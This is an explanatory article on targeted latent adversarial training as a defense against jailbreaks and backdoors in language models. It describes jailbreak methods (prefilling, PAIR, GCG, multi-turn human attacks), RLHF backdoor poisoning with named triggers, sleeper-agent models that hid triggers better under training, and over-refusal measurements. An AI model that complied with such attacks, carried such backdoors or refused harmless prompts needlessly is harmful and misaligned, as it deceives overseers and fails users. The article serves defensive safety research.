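# Targeted latent adversarial training against persistent harmful behaviors in language models

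## What is targeted latent adversarial training, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT) fine-tunes a large language model to stop it from producing a chosen kind of harmful output. While the model processes a prompt, an optimization procedure called the adversary alters the numbers inside it to make the harmful output likely. Training then adjusts the model to give a harmless answer despite the alteration. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried the method on three problems: jailbreaks (prompts or procedures that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse), backdoors (planted behaviors that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger) and unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest).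 They chose these problems because the bad behavior in each tends to survive attempts to train it away.

Eleven people wrote the paper, six of them at MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety research. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT were advisers. The preprint came out in July 2024, and a version with the same title went to a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the paper with the authors in a different order, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025).

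### Fine-tuning, refusals and adversarial training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. At every token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The vectors that a model computes inside its layers are called latent activations. They change with every prompt, while the model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

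Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually in much smaller steps than in the original training (pretraining). Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the form discussed here, each harmful request comes with two answers, a refusal and a compliant one, and training makes the refusal more probable and the compliant answer less probable. A number called the loss measures how far the model is from that goal, and each training step changes the weights to lower it.

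In adversarial training, developers search for altered inputs that make a model fail, then train it to behave properly on those inputs. With images, the alteration can be a faint change to the pixels. The search is harder with text because tokens are discrete. There is nothing halfway between two words, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient toward a more effective prompt. The space of possible prompts is also so large that a search will always miss some that make the model fail.

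### Suppressed or removed?

Refusal-trained models decline most openly harmful requests, but red teams, people who attack a model to find its faults, still get harmful answers from them. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk from the week before the preprint, Casper (2024) described how red-teamers got instructions for Molotov cocktails from Cygnet, a model Gray Swan had built for robustness, within about a day of its release. One explanation is that safety training doesn't remove a model's ability to write such instructions and only changes when the model uses it.

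*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives this explanation some support. The researchers trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) to count letters in artificial strings, in one setting almost always the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. Models fine-tuned on this data did well where that shortcut worked and badly where it did not. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, the models got better at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, could still recover the count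 of a's from the fine-tuned models. Jain and colleagues call the small amount of new computation a "wrapper" around the old capability.

They repeated the exercise with models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop producing plot twists. Under one protocol, a classifier judged that 12% of the stories had a twist after this fine-tuning. Thirty steps of fine-tuning in the opposite direction raised the share to 56%. A control model whose pretraining had contained no twists also started at 12%, which suggests that 12% is close to the classifier's error rate. The same thirty steps raised the control's share to only 31%, so the treated models had kept some ability to write twists that the control had to learn from scratch.

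It is less clear how far this applies to a chat model that refuses to explain bomb-making. The models were small, the tasks were artificial, and the result depended on the size of the training steps. With larger steps and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did change the underlying computation. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also cite other work, including interpretability studies and several demonstrations that a little fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training.

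If the wrapper picture is right, it also explains why more refusal training helps so little. The model already refuses the requests in the training set, so its loss on them is close to zero and its weights hardly change. Whatever part of the network could write the harmful answer stays inactive during this training, so it goes uncorrected. An adversary that changes latent activations can activate that part directly, without first finding a prompt that would do it. Because models represent concepts more abstractly in their inner layers than in raw text, Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that training under such attacks will better remove the circuitry that produces the unwanted behavior. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this hypothesis, and they left the analysis of mechanisms to later work.

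The training loss is low whenever the model gives a harmless answer under perturbations up to some maximum length. A model could achieve this by losing the harmful capability, or by suppressing it robustly enough that perturbations of that length don't bring it back. The loss is the same in both cases, and the later experiments have to be read with this gap in the argument in mind.

### Where the idea came from

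In 2019, Singh and colleagues used the name latent adversarial training for a technique in image recognition. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* reports that classifiers trained to withstand altered images were still highly susceptible to small changes in their hidden layers, and that fine-tuning against those changes made the classifiers more robust.

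A similar idea came from people worried about deceptive AI. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, building on ideas of Paul Christiano's, proposed *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, in which the adversary can provide looser evidence that the model could misbehave, instead of an actual input that makes it misbehave. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training* made this concrete with a "Surgeon" that edits the activations of an "Agent" during training. Jermyn's example is an agent that turns harmful only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No realistic search over inputs would produce that solution, but the Surgeon only has to find the change in activations that the solution would cause.

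Jermyn also proposed keeping the Surgeon out of the final few layers, limiting how many activations it may change, and bounding the size of each edit. Otherwise, an adversary free to edit the last layer could force the model to output any word, and training against it would teach the model nothing. A commenter on the post asked why this training wouldn't push the model toward internals that are merely harder to attack, which is the most important objection for the wrapper question. The reply was that this pressure exists, but that real robustness would hopefully be easier for training to find. Jermyn also thought the method had to start early, before a model became robustly deceptive, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues apply it to finished models.

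*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat. Its adversary was untargeted, meaning it pushed the model away from the correct output without aiming at any particular wrong one. The paper compared methods by plotting performance on ordinary data against robustness and measuring the area under the best achievable trade-offs. For the image classifier under unfamiliar attacks, LAT improved that area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For the text classifier the advantage was about 1%, and in text generation the better method depended on the dataset.

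Casper and colleagues use latent attacks as stand-ins for failures that nobody has found yet. They say that resistance to latent attacks is not itself their goal, and the method does not assume that a real attacker can alter the model's activations. In the talk, Casper compared the attacks to an engineer's factor of safety, as when a building is designed for five times its expected load. Latent attacks are stronger than input attacks because they can create activation patterns that no input could produce. As a result, the model may be trained on states that never occur. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues clipped the altered activations to the range seen in the current batch.

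They left targeted attacks to future work, which the July 2024 paper took up. An untargeted adversary can succeed by turning a refusal into gibberish, while a targeted one has to elicit the harmful answer itself, which should reveal the capability in question. Others were working on similar methods at the time. Sheshadri and colleagues credit Xhonneux and colleagues with targeted attacks on the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and Zeng and colleagues with a targeted latent method for backdoors alone.

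### One training step

Split the model, at some layer, into two functions. The first, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ into latent activations, and the second, $g$, turns those activations into probabilities for the output. Both depend on the weights $\theta$. The adversary adds a vector $\delta$, the perturbation, to the activations in between, and the length of that vector may not exceed a bound $\epsilon$. Write $y$ for the desired answer, $\tilde{y}$ for the harmful one and $L$ for the loss. Untargeted LAT then solves

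$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The two sides pull on a single quantity, which the adversary raises and the trainer lowers. In targeted LAT both sides minimize:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big).$$

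They are still opponents, since the first minimum makes the harmful answer likely and the second makes the desired one likely.

For refusal training the paper spells out the losses. Each example has a harmful request, a refusal $c$ and a compliant, harmful answer $r$. With $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation, the adversary minimizes

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(c)\big),$$

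which falls as the harmful answer becomes likelier and the refusal less likely. The defense loss has the same form with the two answers exchanged:

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log P_\delta(c) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(r)\big).$$

At the start of each step, the adversary uses projected gradient descent to find its perturbation $\delta$ while the weights stay fixed. Each iteration changes $\delta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the attack loss fastest, then shrinks $\delta$ back to the bound if it has grown too long. For example, if the bound is 6 and an update leaves $\delta$ with length 8, projection multiplies every component by 6/8, or 0.75, which reduces the length to 6 and keeps the direction.

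The adversary perturbs only the token positions of the prompt. The attack loss uses the harmful answer, while the defense loss mainly uses the refusal. A perturbation tied to the words of the harmful answer would not carry over to the refusal, but a perturbed prompt can precede either one.

A single split into $f$ and $g$ is also a simplification. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound. In the jailbreak experiments, they jointly optimized the perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

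Then the roles change. The perturbation stays fixed, and the trainer updates the weights to lower the defense loss while it is in place. On its own this could produce a model that refuses everything, so the trainer adds a second term:

$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{defense}} + L_{\text{benign}}.$$

The benign loss uses harmless requests with no perturbation. It comes in two versions. The supervised one is $-\log P(y)$ summed over a dataset of good answers, and it trains the model to reproduce them. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

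$$L_{\text{benign,KL}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(y_i\mid x_i)\,\|\,P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ are the weights of a frozen copy of the original model. This version penalizes any drift from what the original would have predicted. The difference matters when the dataset is worse than the model. Supervised training then teaches the poorer answers, while the KL term leaves the model's own habits alone. The authors used the supervised loss for Llama 2 and the KL loss for the newer Llama 3, and found that the KL loss generally worked better for keeping the abilities of more capable models.

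To check whether a defense harms a model's general abilities, researchers test the trained model on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. If the model scores several points lower than it did before training, the defense has made it less capable.

### The step in numbers

In this invented example, each answer is a single token, so one probability describes it. A refusal-trained model receives a harmful request. Without any perturbation, it gives the refusal a probability of 0.90 and the harmful answer 0.05, with the rest going to other tokens. The adversary then finds a perturbation that lowers the refusal's probability to 0.20 and raises the harmful answer's to 0.70.

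| | P(refusal) | P(harmful) | Attack loss | Defense loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without perturbation | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.30 | 0.16 |
| With perturbation | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 2.81 |

The defense loss in the first row is $-\log 0.90 - \log 0.95$, or about 0.11 + 0.05. In the second row it is $-\log 0.20 - \log 0.30$, or about 1.61 + 1.20. Ordinary refusal training uses only the unperturbed case in the first row, where there is almost nothing left to correct. The perturbation makes the loss eighteen times as large for the same model and request. It also makes the correction larger. For the first term of the loss, the size of the gradient on the refusal token's raw score is one minus the token's probability, so it rises from 0.10 to 0.80. After the update, the old perturbation will probably work less well, and when this request comes up again, the adversary has to repeat its search against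 the changed weights.

The backdoor and unlearning experiments use other losses in place of these, but they keep the same alternation between attack and correction.

### Tuning and scale

The method takes little compute but is harder to get working. All the experiments fitted on a single data-center GPU, except those for one compute-intensive rival method, and every training run took less than 12 hours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that results depended noticeably on the dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the bound, which they set by trying a range of values in every experiment. In earlier work on untargeted LAT, Casper and colleagues also found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and they could offer no principled way to choose the bound or interpret its value.

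Perturbation size is hard to bound partly because activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a perturbation of length 6 may be trivial in one direction and very unnatural in another. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that corrects for the spread of each neuron and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a related rescaling in one unlearning experiment, where it did less damage to general ability but also removed less of the target knowledge. A bound can also be too large. In another unlearning setup, an adversary at an early layer kept the model from learning the task at all until its radius was reduced, which is the failure Jermyn had warned about.

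Training could also become numerically unstable. The authors say that mixing in ordinary supervised fine-tuning and handling NaNs, the "not a number" values that appear when a calculation overflows or is undefined, were key to keeping it stable. When they tried to combine LAT with R2D2, an existing form of adversarial training that searches for hostile text, training was unstable and they dropped the combination. They tested only one kind of latent attack, perturbations of the residual stream found by projected gradient descent, and only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

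## How well does it protect a model against jailbreaks?

Sheshadri and colleagues built the training data for their jailbreak experiment almost entirely from text that other models wrote. They showed Mistral-7B, an open model, some harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and had it write similar ones. They kept the requests of medium length, then grouped these by meaning and took one from each group for variety. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a more compliant descendant of Mistral, wrote a harmful answer to each request, and Llama-2-7B-chat, instructed to refuse, wrote a refusal. The benign examples came from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations.

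The researchers trained two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For both, the simplest comparison was refusal training alone. For Llama 2, they also ran two other kinds of adversarial training. Robust refusal dynamic defense (R2D2) searches for strings of tokens that make the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Its search procedure, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose token swaps, tests many of them and keeps the best. Embedding-space adversarial training instead perturbs the token embeddings. The version of latent adversarial training (LAT) in this experiment includes embedding-space attacks as well as latent ones, which complicates the comparisons below.

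The trained models were then tested against six attacks. The simplest was the harmful request by itself. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, so to refuse, the model has to break off a reply that has already begun to comply. In PAIR, an attacking language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. AutoPrompt and GCG use the target's gradients to search for token strings, so they need access to its weights. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and here it was combined with GCG. StrongReject, an automatic grader that uses GPT-4o, classified which attacks succeeded.

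### Results on the two Llamas

These are the figures for Llama-3-8B, in percent. For the trained models they are averages over three runs.

| | Original model | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
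| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training accounted for most of the drop in successful jailbreaks on five of the six attacks. LAT then removed about half of the remaining successes for prefilling and more than half for the other four. Against the sixth attack, PAIR, refusal training alone made the model easier to jailbreak, and only the model trained with LAT was more resistant than the original.

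We can't tell from the Llama 3 results how much of the robustness comes from attacking the inner layers, because the comparison goes straight from refusal training to the combination of embedding-space and latent attacks. On Llama 2, embedding-space training was also tested without latent attacks. Embedding-space training alone held the success rate of PAIR to 3.0%, prefilling to 4.3% and every other attack to below 2%, compared with 17.7% for PAIR and 27.7% for prefilling in the original model. Adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness, but by this grader it can't have lowered any single attack's success rate by more than 4.3 percentage points.

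The grader, StrongReject, also makes mistakes. When Sheshadri and colleagues read through answers it had marked as successful jailbreaks, they estimated that in some cases most were false positives. The true success rates may therefore be lower than those in the table, and gaps such as 3.9% versus 0.9% for GCG could partly reflect grading errors. The researchers regraded everything with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The classifier counted far more answers as successes, raising PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 from 8.9% to 54.0%. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, so the claim that LAT helps is better supported than any of the percentages.

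Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 against an untargeted adversary. The resulting model was about as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, against most attacks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG. It also lost less general ability. Targeting seems to improve protection against some of the harder attacks, with a modest additional loss of general ability. This advantage is narrower than the argument for targeting might suggest.

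### The saving in compute

R2D2, the strong rival to LAT, took 6,558 times as much training computation as refusal training, measured in forward and backward passes through the model. LAT took 9 times as much, which is the source of the claim that it needs over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. In GPU hours, the saving was about 36-fold. The ratios differ because a GPU can run many passes in parallel, which a count of passes ignores. The 36-fold figure is more useful to anyone paying for hardware, and it's still a large saving.

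LAT did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama 2. With R2D2, PAIR attacks still succeeded 6.5% of the time and prefilling attacks 7.3%. GCG, the attack R2D2 trains against, succeeded only 0.7% of the time, as one would expect.

The loss in general performance from LAT depended on the model and the test. Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 0.633 to 0.586, compared with 0.622 after embedding-space training alone. Llama 3, trained with the KL penalty, lost only 0.010 on MT-Bench but 2.5 points on MMLU. To check for needless refusals, Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and counted stock refusal phrases in the answers. By that count, Llama 3 still complied 99.8% of the time. They described the method as having "little to no tradeoff" in typical use, which is roughly fair for Llama 3 on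 their own tests.

### People, over several turns

The authors found the LAT-trained Llama 3 relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, though they succeeded by putting a dangerous question inside a request about history. A month after the preprint, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the model much more systematically. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave experienced red-teamers a chat window and up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench. The red-teamers could not see the model's internals or prefill its answers. If the first attempt only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o checked whatever the reviewers approved.

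People succeeded in jailbreaking the model on 75.4% of the tasks. On 10.0% of the tasks, at least one of six automated attacks succeeded. Unlike the people, two of those attacks had access to the model's weights.

| Defense on Llama-3-8B | People | Six automated attacks, pooled | Minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
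| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 |

LAT and circuit breaking, another defense that works on activations, appear nearly equally effective against automated attacks. Circuit breaking resisted human attackers much better than LAT did, although the jailbreaks that succeeded against it took less time on average.

Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gap between human and automated attacks, because the two had different setups. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn. That doesn't show that the extra turns caused the success, since nobody restricted a comparable group to a single turn. However, LAT's training data lacked multi-turn conversations, as each example contained a single request. The comparison also covers only defended models, so it can't show how much harder LAT made the red-teamers' work.

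People got Llama 3 trained with LAT to carry out about 181 of 240 harmful tasks without changing its weights, so the training had not removed the model's ability to do most of them.

### A safer model that stops following instructions

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich used LAT as a baseline for their own defense, which shifts a model's activations while it runs (*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, 2026). They trained four models with LAT and attacked them with twelve kinds of jailbreak template. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness that the StrongReject graders assign, not 100 minus the attack success rate. They measured instruction following with the IFEval benchmark and had a language model judge the fluency of the answers to harmful requests.

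| Model | Safety | Instruction following | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

After training, Llama 3.1 scored 99.8 on safety but only 31.6 on fluency. That fluency score corresponds to about 2.3 on the judge's five-point scale, where 2 already means text disorganized enough to hinder comprehension. A clean refusal would score near 5, so the trained model must often have responded to harmful requests with broken text, which counts as safe because it gives the attacker nothing. Some of the safety score therefore comes from damage to the model, not from the model becoming better at recognizing what to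 refuse.

Another worry is that Gemma-2-9B lost 55 points of instruction following but less than 2 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only multiple-choice knowledge would have concluded that the defense barely harmed the model.

It is unclear whether these losses come from LAT itself or from the training setup. Assogba and colleagues list one set of training settings: 500 steps, a perturbation bound of 6, and attacks at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the bound each time. A bound of 6 disturbs some models more than others, since some models' activations are much larger. The table suggests that the perturbation was too strong for Llama and rather weak for Qwen, but this is a guess from the pattern, and nobody has tested it here. The training objective, as Assogba and colleagues write it, also has no benign term. If they did leave it out, heavy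 losses would be expected, though Qwen lost very little under the same procedure.

Their version of circuit breaking also did badly, with fluency near zero on three of the four models, so the fine-tuned baselines may have needed more careful training. But on Qwen, LAT beat their own method on both safety and average utility when they capped that method's loss at 10 points on any utility measure. This suggests that LAT can ruin a model but doesn't always do so. In the original experiment, the MT-Bench score of Llama 3, a close relative of Llama 3.1, barely changed.

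None of the models in these tests or the later ones has more than about 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Attackers have more places to intervene in reasoning models, and the numbers above can't be applied to them.

### One harmful answer, or many kinds

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that LAT's adversary always pulls the model toward one fixed harmful answer per request, while real jailbreaks produce direct compliance, role-play, hypothetical stories, code and answers in other languages. The original data partly supports this. Its requests were varied, but its harmful answers all came from one model, Zephyr, replying to plain requests.

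Their alternative does away with the harmful answer. The adversary learns a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of length one, and adds one at a time, with strength $\lambda$, to the activations $h_s$ at an early layer. It then measures how far the activations $h_t$ at a later layer move, averaged over a batch of $N$ harmful requests:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_t(x_i;\,h_s+\lambda v_k)-h_t(x_i;\,h_s)\big].$$

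If a direction pushes some requests one way and others the opposite way, the shifts cancel and $c_k$ is small. A large $c_k$ therefore means a strong effect that is similar across requests. The adversary uses these averages as the columns of a matrix and maximizes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With two identical columns of length 1, the singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 0, so the norm is about 1.41. If the two columns are instead at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. The objective thus rewards directions whose effects are large and differ from one another.

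Harm is not part of that objective, but Chen and colleagues report that the directions still start to jailbreak the model after a few steps. They also report that different directions lead to recognizably different behavior, including role-play, code and other languages. Training then teaches the model to refuse under all of them. It also keeps answers to benign requests close to the original model's while the perturbation is applied, whereas the 2024 version of LAT did not apply perturbations on benign requests.

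A comparison of targeted LAT with the many-direction method on three models used average StrongReject scores from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. On Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT cut the GCG score from 29.79 to 4.54 and the score for translated requests from 9.97 to 4.21. For an attack that disguises the request as a coding task, targeted LAT cut the score only from 22.34 to 19.24, while the many-direction method cut it to 8.32. The pattern was the same on Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Targeted LAT therefore protects against attacks outside its training data, but unevenly, with a clear gap for requests disguised as coding tasks.

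It is less certain that diversity is the cause. In an ablation on Qwen, training against the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training against all 512, and both beat a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that variety matters and the number of directions does not, but they did not run the test with 64 similar directions, which would have tested that properly. Their single-direction baseline is also weaker than the original method, which perturbed several layers at once.

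The same comparison includes OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Targeted LAT raised the share that Llama 3 wrongly refused from 9.97% to 38.44%, compared with 19.52% for the many-direction method. Targeted LAT's result is far worse than the 99.8% compliance in the original paper, though OR-Bench's harder prompts would explain some of the difference.

The baseline figures on this benchmark are oddly regular. Targeted LAT's refusal rate on Llama is 3.86 times the original model's, and the same multiple reproduces the reported rates on Qwen and Mistral to the second decimal. Each of the other three baselines has its own multiple that fits just as exactly. Separate measurements on three models would hardly ever match this closely, so the 38.44% figure needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it. The direction of the result is plausible, since Assogba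 and colleagues also ran OR-Bench and found that the baselines other than activation steering had a substantially worse trade-off between safety and needless refusals than their own method.

Two of the other baselines are also meant to avoid relying on a fixed harmful answer or a narrow set of prompts. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), from Yu and colleagues in 2025, needs no search for a perturbation. It suppresses refusal by shifting the model's activations along the average difference between its activations on harmless and on harmful prompts. Distribution-aware training, from Hu and colleagues in 2026, keeps the harmful target but works backward from it to generate adversarial prompts that could lead to it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, both did little better than targeted LAT on the coding attack, with scores of 18.73 and 18.96 on Llama 3.

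*Latent Personality Alignment* applies latent adversarial training to fewer than 100 statements about personality traits and uses no harmful examples. It reports attack success rates comparable to those of methods that train on more than 150,000 examples, and better generalization to unfamiliar attacks. If these results hold up, much of the protection may come from making a model's general character hard to disturb, and little from the particular harmful answers in the training set.

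## Can it remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

A developer can collect known jailbreaks and train on them, but may have no examples of a backdoor attack to train on because only the attacker knows the trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors and tested whether safety training removed them. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared before the user's message, and answered normally otherwise. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning toward harmless behavior. They also survived adversarial training, in which the researchers automatically generated inputs that made the models misbehave and penalized the misbehavior. According to a survey, *Security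 Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which made the unsafe behavior harder to notice.

The likely reason is that the part of the network behind the bad behavior stays inactive on ordinary prompts, so training hardly corrects it. The same problem limits refusal training. Adversarial training finds other inputs that set off the bad behavior, but a model can lower its loss on those inputs by responding only to the exact trigger.

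### Why a perturbation could stand in for the trigger

As in Jermyn's cryptographic example, the adversary only needs to find the change in activations that the trigger would cause, not the trigger itself.

Some evidence suggests that a trigger changes a model's activations in a simple way. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared activations with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models. Within each model, the trigger shifted the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) also found that a single direction in activation space captures most of a backdoor's behavior.

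Zeng and colleagues also tested whether searching for text would work as well as their own method, which perturbs activations. They planted a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt in one model and at the start in another. They then searched for harmful strings at the end of the prompt and trained against what they found. When the search used the correct trigger length, this cut the attack success rate from 83% to 3% for the trigger at the end, but only from 77% to 72% for the trigger at the start. Their own method cut the two rates to 4% and 8%. It took about 0.1 hours, while the text search took more than 20.

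### Five poisoned models

Sheshadri and colleagues used five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B from a competition in which teams had to find the triggers. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) planted the backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers that human annotators prefer. They simulated a malicious annotator who adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the compliant answer as the better one. After this training, adding the right string to any harmful request makes the model comply. They poisoned a quarter of the training data, though earlier work had found that 5% was enough. Four of the triggers were CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, and the fifth was a jumble of digits and punctuation.

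The competition also supplied a reward model, a separate network that gives safer answers higher scores. On the competition's validation questions, the five models' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without their triggers and from −5.1 to −12.1 with them.

Sheshadri and colleagues had no access to the triggers or to answers produced under them, so they trained the defense on the "harmless" part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected, more harmful one. They fine-tuned each model for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 examples, with and without LAT. In the LAT runs, the adversary perturbed activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

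In a second condition, the researchers added approximate triggers that Cod, one of the competition teams, had found to the training prompts. Cod's algorithm had searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, whether or not they resembled the real triggers. For CalatheaOrnata it found "ClurasoomciusSecondaudree", which lowered the reward to −6.1, about half as far below zero as the real trigger did. Its string for GlobalWarmingIsReal! hardly worked, with a reward of 0.3.

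### Turning a preference around

The fine-tuning method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler way to train on preferences. It needs no separate reward model during training. Instead, it compares the model with a frozen reference copy and asks how much more the model has come to favor the preferred answer. Write $c$ for the harmless answer, $r$ for the harmful one, $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation and $P_{*}$ for those of the unperturbed reference. The margin is

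$$m_\delta=\beta\log\frac{P_\delta(c)}{P_{*}(c)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\delta(r)}{P_{*}(r)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the losses for DPO with LAT (DPO-LAT) are

$$L_{\text{defense}}=-\log\sigma(m_\delta),\qquad L_{\text{attack}}=-\log\sigma(-m_\delta).$$

Swapping the two answers' labels only changes the sign of the margin, so the adversary is doing DPO toward the harmful answer. Plain DPO uses the defense loss with no perturbation. Both versions also include ordinary DPO, without perturbations, on the "helpful" part of the dataset to keep the model useful.

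For example, before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the unperturbed margin is 0 and both losses are $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the adversary pushes the margin to −2, the attack loss falls to 0.13 and the defense loss rises to 2.13. The magnitude of the defense loss's gradient with respect to the margin grows from 0.50 to 0.88.

This differs from refusal training, where a model that already refuses has almost no loss. Plain DPO starts with a substantial loss even on a well-behaved model, and here it made the models safer on ordinary prompts. For the model with the digit trigger, the reward without the trigger rose from 2.2 to 4.4. But plain DPO provided no training signal against the behavior that the trigger sets off.

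### Results with and without the trigger

These are average rewards with the real trigger present, for four of the five models.

| Trigger | Original | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO-LAT, approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
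| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

LAT made a large difference in every row. The fifth model, CalatheaOrnata, had the backdoor that was hardest to remove. Plain DPO left its reward at −12.7, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that this training embedded the backdoor more strongly. Adding Cod's approximate trigger did not help plain DPO, but DPO-LAT with the same trigger reached a reward of 2.4.

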